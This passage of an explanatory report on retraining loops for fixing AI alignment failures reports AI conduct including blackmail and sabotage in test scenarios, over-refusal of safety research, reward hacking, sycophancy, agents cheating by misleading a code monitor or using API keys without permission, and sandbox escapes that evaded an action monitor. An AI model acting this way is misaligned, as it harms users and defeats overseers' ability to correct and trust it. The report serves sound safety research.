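Losses also need a limit, which is easier to set honestly before the first round than after seeing the results. A developer might let helpfulness fall by at most 2 points and allow no increase in false claims that a file can't be opened. If a round breaks a limit, the developer goes back to the previous model and changes the mix of data.

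Changing the detector is sometimes the right response to a plateau. By the end of the third round in the example, the labelling model would have to read about 160 flagged cases to find one real failure, assuming the earlier false positive rate of 5 per cent. A new detector that caught 60 per cent of the hard kind of failure would cut the number of those failures from 156 to about 81 in one round, a reduction that would take the old detector about eight more rounds.

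## Do the corrections carry over to cases nobody flagged?

A lower failure rate after retraining can mean three things. The target model may have learned better answers only to the flagged prompts. It may have learned a surface rule, such as apologising for a failed upload whenever someone mentions a spreadsheet. Or its underlying behaviour may have changed, so that it no longer claims to have done work it hasn't, whatever the tool or task.

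### Telling the outcomes apart

Rerunning the flagged prompts can't tell these outcomes apart, because the model passes them in all three cases. A developer needs at least three more kinds of prompt for the false claim about the spreadsheet.

| Test prompts | Learned only the flagged prompts | Learned a surface rule | Changed the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flagged prompts again | Pass | Pass | Pass |
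| New requests about spreadsheets that won't open | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Similar requests about spreadsheets that do open | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Requests for a web search that returns nothing | Fail | Fail | Pass |

In practice, corrections usually carry over in part. Suppose retraining cuts false claims from 20 to 2 per cent on new spreadsheets and from 20 to 14 per cent on web searches, which were absent from the training data. Then a third of the improvement (6 points out of 18) has carried over to web searches.

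The table leaves out a less obvious pattern, in which the failure disappears except when a prompt resembles the data that caused it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on code with undisclosed security holes. Training on such code alone makes models misbehave in unrelated conversations, for instance by praising Nazis, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. The team then trained the models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest chat. Even after all 10,000, models could look aligned on the usual test questions and still misbehave when the prompt asked for the reply as a Python string.

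Mixing the good and bad data had a similar effect. When insecure code was a fifth of the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of the usual questions, but to 22.3 per cent when the system prompt asked for the Python format. A failure-driven loop would correct the insecure code itself, which the chat data did not do, so direct corrections may work better. Still, it makes sense to include details of the original failure in some held-out tests, such as the same file type and tool-log format.

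### Anthropic's attempt to fix blackmail

After Anthropic released Claude 4, the first model family it had audited for alignment during training, it found that correcting a model on a test may not correct its behaviour elsewhere. In one fictional scenario, the model reads emails showing that someone is having an affair and is about to shut the model down. Claude 4 models sometimes used the affair to blackmail that person. The audit also found that the models were more open to jailbreaks and harmful system prompts.

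Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute the blackmail mainly to a gap in safety training, nearly all of which used chats without tools. They suggest that when the model had to act as an agent, it fell back on its pretraining and behaved as an AI would in a dramatic story. In a related test on sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story was not called Claude.

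They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured its average rate of misbehaviour across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Approximate size | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with responses that discuss ethics | 30 million tokens | 3% |
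| A larger set of the same | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

The most direct fix was the least effective. Claude wrote scenarios with the same structure as the tests, and a judge model kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted temptation. Training on these transcripts lowered the failure rate by only 7 points.

The researchers added a system prompt during sampling so that the responses would include reasons. In the best version, they told the model to acknowledge uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. They removed this prompt before training, as ThinkSafe did with its instruction to refuse. The reasons appeared in the visible response because the researchers had turned off the model's extended thinking.

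In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant takes no action. In one example, a security architect at a power grid asks whether to let automated defences affect more of the network before a person has to approve their actions. Claude declines to name a threshold, leaves the decision to the people responsible, and suggests ways to speed up approval.

Training on dilemmas similar to the tests did not improve the model's results on Anthropic's held-out automated audits. Training on the advice data improved them, and gave the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of the audit, better than even the 85-million-token set. Anthropic's released models fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on the test-like dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5,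 which was not trained on them.

The experiment doesn't show how much it helped that the advice data was unlike the test, because that data also had better responses. Claude drafted each response, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should think and behave. Without this rewriting, the failure rate was 19 per cent, barely below the starting point, so the quality of the corrections mattered a great deal. The corrections didn't need a stronger labelling model. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote them because the more capable Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the failure.

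Kutasov and colleagues also taught principles without demonstrations. They took a base model that had not yet been trained to chat and trained it on invented documents that discussed the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. None of the stories targeted blackmail, yet the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. In experiments with a smaller Claude model, the advantage lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding tool definitions to ordinary safety-training prompts also helped a little, though the model never needed the tools.

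All this evidence comes from one developer, which wrote the constitution, the training data and the tests. The three scenarios cover a narrow range of misconduct, and most experiments used small and mid-sized Claude models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on these tests, but Anthropic had also changed the model's rewards and other training data, so the score can't be credited to these datasets alone. The researchers don't claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking in training that rewards it. They also started with a failure that people had already recognised, and no detector chose their training cases. The results are therefore much more relevant to what a labelling model should write than to which cases a retraining loop should select.

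### Over-refusal and matched harmless examples

A surface rule is easiest to see when the correction is a refusal. If every training example pairs a harmful request with a refusal, the model can do as well in training by refusing anything worded like those requests as by learning which requests are harmful.

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this by removing only the harm from training prompts. For example, they changed a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents into one about getting documents out of a cabinet legally and securely. A Llama 3 model without safety training refused 3.6 per cent of these harmless versions. After supervised fine-tuning on refusals alone, it refused all of them and 96 per cent of much looser paraphrases.

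The mathematics of a single training step helps to explain this. Let h be a harmful prompt and b a harmless one. A small step of size η that makes the model likelier to refuse h changes the log-probability of refusing b by about

η × ∇log p(refuse | h) · ∇log p(refuse | b)

where each ∇ (gradient) lists how the log-probability responds to every weight in the model. If the two prompts share a topic and phrasing, their gradients point in similar directions and the product is large and positive. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) traces over-refusal to this overlap, and proposes an extra training stage that first pulls apart the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless-but-similar prompts.

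A simpler remedy is to add harmless prompts that share the same features, each with a helpful answer. Generic prompts help much less. When Xue and colleagues mixed the refusals with about 22,000 ordinary instructions, the Llama 3 model still refused 96 per cent of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. With 248 harmless prompts made from the harmful ones, it refused 1 per cent. On a set of harmless prompts designed to look harmful, refusals fell from nearly 100 to 59 per cent. But on one test, the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse rose from 1.4 to 8 per cent. These figures are rough because the scorer looked for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot".

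Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, came closer to the loop because they selected prompts by how often the target model failed on them. They sampled 64 responses to each of 5,000 jailbreak prompts and had three safety classifiers vote on every response. They kept the prompts that sometimes jailbroke the model and paired each with one of the model's own safe responses. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after supervised fine-tuning on half of these pairs.

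| Training data | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless lookalikes refused | Plain harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Hardest half, plus as many harmless lookalikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random half, plus as many harmless lookalikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

Harmless lookalikes undid much of the damage, but not all. Choosing the hardest prompts instead of random ones stopped more jailbreaks but also made the model refuse more lookalikes. Suppose users send ten harmless lookalikes for every jailbreak. Over 1,000 jailbreaks and 10,000 lookalikes, choosing the hardest prompts would prevent 28 more harmful responses than choosing random ones and cause 1,900 more refusals, or about 68 for each harmful response prevented. That might be acceptable when the harmful responses are instructions for making a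 weapon, but not when they are rude jokes.

For the spreadsheet assistant, the matched cases are files that open even though the log shows something suspicious, such as a warning or a failed first attempt. In these cases, the assistant should compare the totals and report them.

Agents can also over-refuse. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. They found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused safety research tasks, which a developer who counted only sabotage would have missed.

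### When fixing one failure worsens another

A correction can also strengthen a failure that nobody was looking for. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) studies methods that train a model to agree with itself, usually using its own outputs as labels. These methods don't search for failures, but retraining loops use similar steps. CoAct, for example, treats the target model's most common answer as the preferred one.

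They first trained open models to have one fault each, such as cheating on tests or confirming a user's wrong arithmetic, and then applied consistency training. Two of the methods use pairs of prompts, one plain and one with a misleading addition. One method trains the model to match its activations across the two prompts, and the other trains it to match its responses. The table gives the average change in percentage points over 20 runs.

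| Fault | Matching activations | Matching responses |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Matching activations increased sycophancy in 18 of the 20 runs. For matching responses, the increase could be chance.

The researchers think that consistency training removes unstable faults and reinforces stable ones. Their reward-hacking models cheated in many different ways, whereas the sycophantic ones followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise. The sycophantic models often gave sycophantic answers even to the plain prompts, so training them to copy those answers spread the fault. Earlier studies that applied the same two methods to ordinary models, which usually answer plain prompts well, did not find this harm.

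Some loops sample k responses to a prompt and train on the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove a simple rule for that step. Let

η(s) = P(response has the fault | its score is s)

If the fault rate η never falls as the score s increases, picking the top-scoring of k responses makes the fault at least as common as picking one at random, and increasing k never makes it less common. If η never rises with s, selection never makes the fault more common. A developer can check this before training by sorting a few hundred responses by score and counting other faults, such as flattery, among the top ones. In the researchers' experiments the curves were nearly flat, so selection by score explains little of the effect. They suspect that the general change in the kind of text the model trains on matters more, but they haven't established this.

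Labels from a stronger model did not help in the one case tested. When labels from a 70B model replaced a quarter or half of the labels for a reward-hacking Llama 8B model, training removed less of the cheating. Training removed more when the replacement labels came from an ordinary 8B model.

Harmful compliance rose too, although none of the training was about harmful requests. On StrongREJECT, where 0 is safest and 1 is worst, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. The experiment used artificial faults in deliberately damaged models, and language models judged many of the results. On average, instruction-tuned models showed almost no increase in sycophancy, so a loop that starts from a finished chat model may be less risky. Still, the results are a good reason to test for known failures after every round, including those that earlier rounds fixed.

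### Designing the held-out test

Developers often make a test set by holding back a random tenth of their data. If a detector has filled the data with variations on one false claim, those variations will appear in both the training and test sets, and a model that has learned a surface rule will pass. It is better to hold back whole kinds of case, for example by training on spreadsheets, databases and calendars and testing only on web searches and email.

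The number of kinds then matters more than the number of prompts. Suppose that a share f of all kinds of situation still cause the failure, and that the test covers k kinds chosen at random. The chance that it includes none of the bad ones is

(1 − f)ᵏ

If f is 10 per cent and the developer tests three kinds of situation, that probability is 73 per cent, however many responses the developer samples from each. Getting it below 5 per cent takes 29 kinds. This is only a guide, because nobody can really choose kinds of situation at random, but it shows that a perfect score on three scenarios proves little.

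The scorer should be independent of the detector and the labelling model, partly because judges tend to favour models trained on related models' output. Gupta and colleagues used the same three classifiers to choose training prompts and to count successful jailbreaks afterwards. As with ThinkSafe, harm that the classifiers miss could therefore have gone unnoticed at both stages. Having people grade even a few hundred test responses would help catch such harm.

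The test also needs ordinary tasks, such as mathematics, coding and writing, along with the harmless lookalikes. Developers should also run the whole test on the model from before the round. Without that baseline, readers could take the 49 per cent refusal rate in Gupta and colleagues' table to mean that training had failed to fix over-refusal, when training had more than doubled the refusal rate.

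Tests that use single prompts miss failures that take several turns to develop. The spreadsheet assistant might admit that the file wouldn't open, then say the totals look fine when the user asks again. Multi-turn audits look for such cases by simulating a whole conversation or working environment. In a follow-up to its blackmail research, Anthropic devised settings where an agent's failure could do harm and simulated them with Petri, its open-source auditing tool. Blackmail in the original tests had become much rarer by then, but the audits found new kinds of concerning behaviour.

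### Models that suspect a test

All these tests depend on the model behaving the same way in a test as in use, and that is becoming less safe to assume. The UK AI Security Institute reported on its pre-release testing in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In 96 per cent of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

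To consider the possibility is not to believe it, or to act on it. But if a model does behave better when it suspects a test, the measured failure rate can be far too low. Let a be the share of test runs in which the model is suspicious, f₁ its failure rate in those runs, and f₀ its failure rate in the others. The test measures

a × f₁ + (1 − a) × f₀

Suppose the model suspects it is being tested in 96 per cent of test cases, and that it never fails when suspicious but fails 10 per cent of the time otherwise. The test would then show a failure rate of 0.4 per cent. If the model were suspicious in only a tenth of real tasks, it would fail in 9 per cent of them.

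Nobody has published all the figures needed for this calculation for a leading model. Anthropic published some of them for Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of its automated audit transcripts, tools that read the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier Claude models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much. Claude 4.6 mentioned being tested so often that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, concluded its own tests could not provide reliable evidence of alignment, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

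The same uncertainty makes it hard to credit retraining for an improvement. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of being tested.

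Bad behaviour in a test is still informative when the model says it thinks the situation is simulated, though good behaviour deserves less weight if the model suspects a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran simulated versions of the July incident. Mythos 5 often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure.

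Test scorers that see only a model's actions can also miss misbehaviour. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, researchers told models to break out while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. When Mythos 5.2 made an attempt, it escaped without triggering an alert 45 per cent of the time, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 per cent of all runs. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

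Developers can try to measure how much a model's suspicion of being tested changes its behaviour by running the same task in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one built from real files and logs. If the model fails more often on the realistic version, the ordinary test understates its failure rate. Developers can also weaken the model's sense of being tested by altering its activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Hua and colleagues in which this made a model act more as it would in normal use. It also cites Devbunova's warning that probes for test awareness can react to a prompt's format instead, so developers should check these probes on real and invented tasks with the same format.

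## How well does the loop work when an AI agent runs it?

Running the loop takes many small decisions, such as which prompts to generate, how much ordinary data to mix in, how hard to train and when to stop. Developers usually make these decisions by trial and error, and some have let AI agents make them instead. In the experiments so far, agents have reduced most of the failures they were given, sometimes by a lot. But they try many things and keep whatever scores best, so the results depend heavily on what the score doesn't measure.

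### From one example to a retrained model

Zhang and colleagues' agent, A3, starts from a single example of bad behaviour, such as one found by an auditing tool. A model first writes a hypothesis about what in the prompt caused the failure. For the false claim about the spreadsheet, the hypothesis might be that the assistant makes up results when a tool returns an error. A3 then proposes new hypotheses, each differing from an earlier one in at most two ways. For example, the tool might be a database, or the user might be in a hurry.

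For each hypothesis, A3 generates 20 prompts meant to cause the failure and 20 harmless counterparts. It records how often the target model fails on the first kind and is needlessly cautious on the second, then uses these results to choose the next hypotheses. The experiments ran ten iterations with five or six hypotheses each, for a total of roughly 1,100 prompts of each kind.

A3 then sets aside about a tenth of the hypotheses, preferably ones quite unlike the rest, to test the model on new kinds of cases. The remaining hypotheses supply both the training and validation prompts. Holding out whole hypotheses is a better test than splitting the prompts at random, but it covers only five or six kinds of cases.

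Finally, a fine-tuning agent trains the target model with SFT and LoRA, reads the results, changes the settings and trains again, up to 30 times. The settings include the learning rate, the share of ordinary data and the weight given to each hypothesis. The goal is a failure rate below 5 per cent and a loss of no more than 1 per cent on capability tests, with as little needless caution as possible. Claude Sonnet 4 judges the responses. To make judging easier, A3 tells it whether each request was unsafe and what a good response would do.

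A3 covers most of the loop, but it looks for failures only before training. It doesn't run a second round to find new failures in the retrained model.

The results were good for Qwen-2.5-7B. On a sycophancy test written by other researchers, its failure rate fell from 68 to 42 per cent, and its score on an outside test of political neutrality rose from 45.7 to 70.4 per cent. Its scores on two difficult knowledge tests hardly changed. But on the new kinds of sycophancy prompt that A3 had set aside for testing, the failure rate was only 5.3 per cent, so a developer who relied on A3's own test would have thought the problem almost solved. A3's sycophancy data consist mainly of conversations in which a user rejects a correct answer, and the outside sycophancy test probably covers other forms too.

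A3 did much less for Llama-3.1-8B, which lost other abilities easily during fine-tuning. With the settings Zhang and colleagues tuned by hand for Qwen, Llama's score on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro fell from 46 to 12 per cent. The agent avoided this by devoting 85 per cent of the training budget to ordinary data, but then sycophancy fell by only about 2 points and needless caution by about 6. The researchers suggest mixing safety data into a model's general training instead of adding it in a separate stage afterwards.

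### Why the fixed recipe did worse

The fixed recipe that A3 beat is close to one round of the training loop, since it keeps the 10% of prompts that draw the worst responses and trains on rewrites. Zhang and colleagues generated the prompts with Bloom, a tool for writing test prompts, and tested the result on nesting jailbreaks, which combine several simple jailbreaks in one prompt.

| Test prompts | Failures on harmful prompts | Needless caution on harmless prompts |
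|---|---|---|
| Validation set | 19% | 8.3% |
| New kinds of case | 12.7% | 0.9% |

The model trained with the recipe failed on 12.7 per cent of the harmful prompts in the test on new kinds of case, clearly missing the goal of 5 per cent. If the test contained about 110 harmful prompts, a tenth of the total, that is 14 failures. A model with a true failure rate of 5 per cent would very rarely fail that often.

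Zhang and colleagues give two likely reasons. A3 adapts its prompts to what it has already found, which Bloom doesn't do by default. A3 also adjusts the training mix to balance failures against needless caution. Both reasons are plausible, but the second fits the table's row for new kinds of case better than the row for the validation set. Changing the mix mainly lowers one error rate while raising the other. On the new kinds of case, the model was almost never too cautious, so giving more weight to harmful prompts might have reduced failures without adding much needless caution. On the validation set, both error rates were high, and a different mix probably wouldn't have lowered both. The more likely problem there is that the recipe's training data lacked the right prompts.

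The comparison also favoured A3. The validation prompts came from the same hypotheses as A3's training data, but Bloom generated the recipe's prompts separately. A3 could try 30 combinations of settings, and the researchers don't report a similar search for the recipe. The recipe also ran for only one round. In a second round, a developer would look for prompts on which the retrained model still failed, which is a simple way of adapting. The result is evidence against a single pass with fixed settings, but provides little evidence about a loop that repeats.

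It also doesn't show that choosing the worst prompts was a mistake. In Gupta, Shah and Zhang's experiment, training on the hardest prompts stopped more jailbreaks than training on random ones, although it also caused more over-refusal. A better test would be to give the recipe's data to A3's fine-tuning agent and then run a second round, but Zhang and colleagues did not try this.

### Agents that design the training method

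A3 works within a fixed pipeline. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) let agents propose the training method as well as the data. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours. The ten failures included deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and reward hacking, and the target models had 2 to 7 billion parameters.

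Each agent read a survey of earlier research, which other agents had compiled, and wrote a short paper describing its proposed method before it saw any results. A monitor checked the code. The agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored the model. The agents posted their results to a shared forum and built on one another's work.

The rules barred the agents from writing training responses themselves or getting them from any stronger model, so the study leaves out the loop's labelling step. It tests whether an agent can repair a model with public datasets, templates and the model's own responses, which 74 per cent of the methods used.

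Each failure had three to five benchmarks that the agents tried to improve. On each one, the score was

share of the gap closed = (result after training − result before) / (1 − result before)

so a model that went from 60 to 80 per cent closed half of the gap to a perfect result. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares (multiply the n shares together and take the nth root). It is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent can't win by doing very well on just one.

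Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues then used that benchmark to choose one of the leading methods for further tests, some of them on models up to 4.7 times as large. An audit with Petri was a cleaner test because it played no part in that choice. In the audit's simulated conversations, the chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure.

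Working on several benchmarks at once seems to have been essential. One team worked on a single benchmark for prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in data that the model reads. Its best method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that benchmark, but −11.9 and 2.0 per cent on two other prompt-injection benchmarks. Three more teams each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark, and their gains did not carry over to the others on average.

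Methods that did better on the benchmarks did not always produce safer models in the audits either. Chen and colleagues audited four of the deception methods on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the bottom of the leaderboard 8.1, one near the middle 5.4 and the winner 5.7. The winner therefore showed no visible safety benefit over the method near the middle. With only four methods audited for each of two failures, though, they could not tell whether safety gains stop at the middle of the leaderboard.

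### Better data or a better training method?

Chen and colleagues tested how far better training data alone could improve a model by repeating the search on sycophancy with fewer options.

| What the agents could use | Largest share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| SFT on public data, unchanged | 6.0% |
| SFT on any permitted data, including the model's own responses | 4.5% |
| The same, plus a KL term | 18.7% |
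| Any permitted method | 26.4% |

Here the KL term penalizes the model for diverging from a frozen copy of itself. The copy's prompt might omit the user's opinion, in which case the model learns to answer as it would have without that pressure. The winning method with no restrictions also altered the copy's activations to make it less sycophantic.

These figures suggest that a developer using plain SFT could spend a long time improving the data for little gain. But they come from one run per row, on one failure in a 2-billion-parameter model. The agents also could not use corrections from a stronger model, which might have made SFT more effective.

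The deception results include a method much closer to the loop. One human researcher proposed sampling the target model's answers under pressure and training mainly on the prompts where its answers contradicted its own knowledge. The model would write the corrected answers itself when instructed to be honest, then train on them with that instruction removed. This was the best human idea for reducing deception. The agents' best method used pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, so the model had to learn to correct only the false one. It did not focus on prompts the model had failed. Anthropic says it did about 20 per cent better than the human idea. The two methods differed in other ways, and the agents had many more attempts, so this doesn't show that matched pairs are better than targeting failures. A developer could easily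 combine the two.

### The comparison with human researchers

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each method. Chen and colleagues implemented the methods, and the agents overtook the best of them after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the human methods closed an average of 20 per cent of the gap, while the agents' best method averaged 85 per cent over several runs.

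The researchers could not see how their ideas performed or revise them, while each team of agents tried about 150 methods and kept the best. That gives the agents an advantage even if their ideas are no better. Suppose all 150 methods are equally good, but chance gives their measured scores a standard deviation of about 4 points. The highest score would be, on average, about 2.6 standard deviations above the true value, so the top-scoring method would appear 10 to 11 points better than it is.

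This could not explain the whole difference on deception, and the improvements on the hidden benchmark and in the audits are further evidence that the methods worked. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They think it supports a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine them.

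Cost is a stronger reason to use the agents. Each costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the GPUs. The human researchers earned $150 an hour, or $1,200 for one idea that took the full eight hours. In 30 further runs, starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results. But these agents had read the same published research as the others, so the result shows only that they could choose their own starting point.

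### A weaker model trains a stronger one

Developers would most like help with their newest model, which may be more capable than any agent available to train it. Chen and colleagues tested a version of this situation, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the agent and an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 as the target model. The checkpoint had received some initial training with alignment data, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. The agent was only slightly weaker than the target, scoring 156 to the target's 158 on an index that combines many capability benchmarks.

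Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. It had to reduce all ten failures at once, and the researchers rejected any attempt that made one of them significantly worse, increased over-refusal or made the model more aware of being tested. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 datasets. The best had about 2,400 examples, made from simple templates and public data. Training on it closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8.

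This is an impressive result for so little data. The training of Tülu 3, an open model, used about 300,000 preference pairs. But the 65 per cent is the best score Sonnet 5 found while using Petri scores to choose between datasets, so it is not a held-out result. In the experiments on small models, Petri was a separate final test. Anthropic's full alignment training also has to deal with many problems outside these ten failures. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains would last through further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a developer would need to know before replacing any of the usual training.

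An earlier project shows why results from small models need checking at full scale. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. They measured how much of the performance gap the agents closed between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels. The agents closed 97 per cent of the gap, while two of the researchers had closed 23 per cent after seven days of tuning existing methods. But when the team tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, performance improved by only half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect that the signals they got from the larger model were not good enough, and that a better way of questioning it might have helped.

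Turning a raw base model into a complete assistant is also harder for agents. *PostTrainBench* (2026), published in March, gives them ten hours on one GPU to do this for a given benchmark. The best agent averaged 23.2 per cent, against 51.1 per cent for the versions the models' developers had trained. By November the gap was smaller, at least for one base model. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports 36.5 per cent for an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, against 44.8 per cent for the developer's version. These benchmarks mostly measure capabilities, so they show how well agents can train a model in general, not how well they can align one.

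### Restoring a model's refusals

In a small experiment in November 2026, Skye and Eam let the stronger model write the corrections (*Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*). They started with a version of Gemma 4 12B that someone had altered to stop it refusing harmful requests, and gave GPT 6.1 Sol 12 hours to make it safe again while keeping it useful.

The agent wrote example conversations, ran SFT on them, checked the result on 338 development questions and tried again. Each attempt started from the altered model with a fresh LoRA correction. The chosen version was trained on 1,098 distinct conversations, some used more than once. In one, a user wants to tell a client that a repair is finished when nobody has started it. The assistant refuses and helps write an honest update.

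Skye and Eam tested the chosen version on 337 held-out questions. GPT-6 Luna judged each response three times, so the totals in the table are larger than the number of questions.

| Result on held-back questions | Official Gemma 4 12B | Altered version | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful help | 26 of 663 | 470 of 663 | 1 of 663 |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 8 of 348 | 0 of 348 | 25 of 348 |
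| Combined score | 79.5 | 45.5 | 93.3 |

The retrained model gave less harmful help than the official release, but refused harmless requests about three times as often. Its refusal rate on these requests was 7.2 points higher than the altered version's. This exceeded the 5-point limit the researchers had set, although the model had met the limit on the development questions. A combined score of 93.3 would have hidden the problem. The test had only 116 harmless questions, which makes the limit hard to check. The increase amounts to 25 judgements, or about eight questions, so a few different questions could have changed whether the model met the limit.

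The held-back questions came from the same two public test sets as the development questions, so they show little about new kinds of failure. The task may also have been unusually easy, because the original Gemma had already learned when to refuse and the alteration may have suppressed that knowledge without erasing it. The false spreadsheet claim could be harder to correct if the assistant never learned to be honest about failed tools.

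### Side effects and cheating

Researchers set limits on side effects in several of these projects, and some of the best-scoring models came close to a limit or exceeded it. Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if a capability score fell by more than chance could explain. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a score could fall by 11 to 13 points before they rejected the method. The best methods passed, but the models got worse at following detailed instructions for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

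In a larger experiment, 12 agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of harm together in a model with 32 billion parameters. The best version that passed every check scored 21.6. Another scored 48.0, but the researchers rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. Of the 73 versions they rejected, 69 had this fault. The winner was right at the limit for over-refusal. When hundreds of versions are tested, a few that refuse slightly too often will pass by luck, and these are likely to have high safety scores. A developer should therefore retest the winner on new harmless prompts before using it.

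Chen and colleagues used Claude models to check the records of all 1,601 attempts for cheating and confirmed it in 39, or 2.4 per cent. In 26, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent imitated a benchmark's format in its training data, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor that approved its code. (Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating.) Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three on its leaderboard, through a lucky rerun, and none became a reported result.

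This is reassuring about the published results, but it doesn't show that 2.4 per cent is the true rate. Claude Opus 4.8 both ran the agents and confirmed the cheating, so it may have missed cheating that it would not recognise. The monitor also read the agents' reasoning. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to write down what it is doing, but warns that later models may not. This warning is more serious because the UK AI Security Institute found that newer models solve more problems without visible reasoning.

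Other agents have cheated in ways that nobody expected. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, agents could submit answers as often as they liked, so some changed one answer at a time and worked out the correct label from the change in score. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Chen and colleagues prevented this by having agents submit a trained model instead of a list of answers. On *PostTrainBench*, some agents trained on the test questions, downloaded a finished model instead of training one, or found API keys and used them without permission. Wen and colleagues advise testing whatever the agents discover on new datasets, which catches many tricks that depend on one benchmark, including some that nobody thought to look for.

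### Failures that nobody can measure yet

An agent can't reduce a failure that has no test. Chen and colleagues accept this limit and added "well-characterized" to their title to reflect it. An earlier version of the study was called *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They propose training models to predict which failures the next model will have, finding better ways to estimate rare ones, and building a tool that turns a few examples of a new failure into a test. A3 already does part of what that tool would do, since it needs only one example to start. But somebody still has to notice that example, and the detector may be least likely to flag the most important failures.

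A deeper objection is that people may be unable to tell whether an agent's work is right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) raises this concern about a plan to have AI agents do more and more of the research on aligning their successors. The problem can arise even if the agents don't sabotage anything. Some research tasks have no clear test of success, and on some of those, human judgement is wrong in consistent ways. One example is deciding what a good benchmark result implies about a model's real-world behaviour. If people reward agents for work that looks right, the remaining errors will mostly be ones people don't notice, much as training on a detector's findings leaves behind the failures the detector misses.

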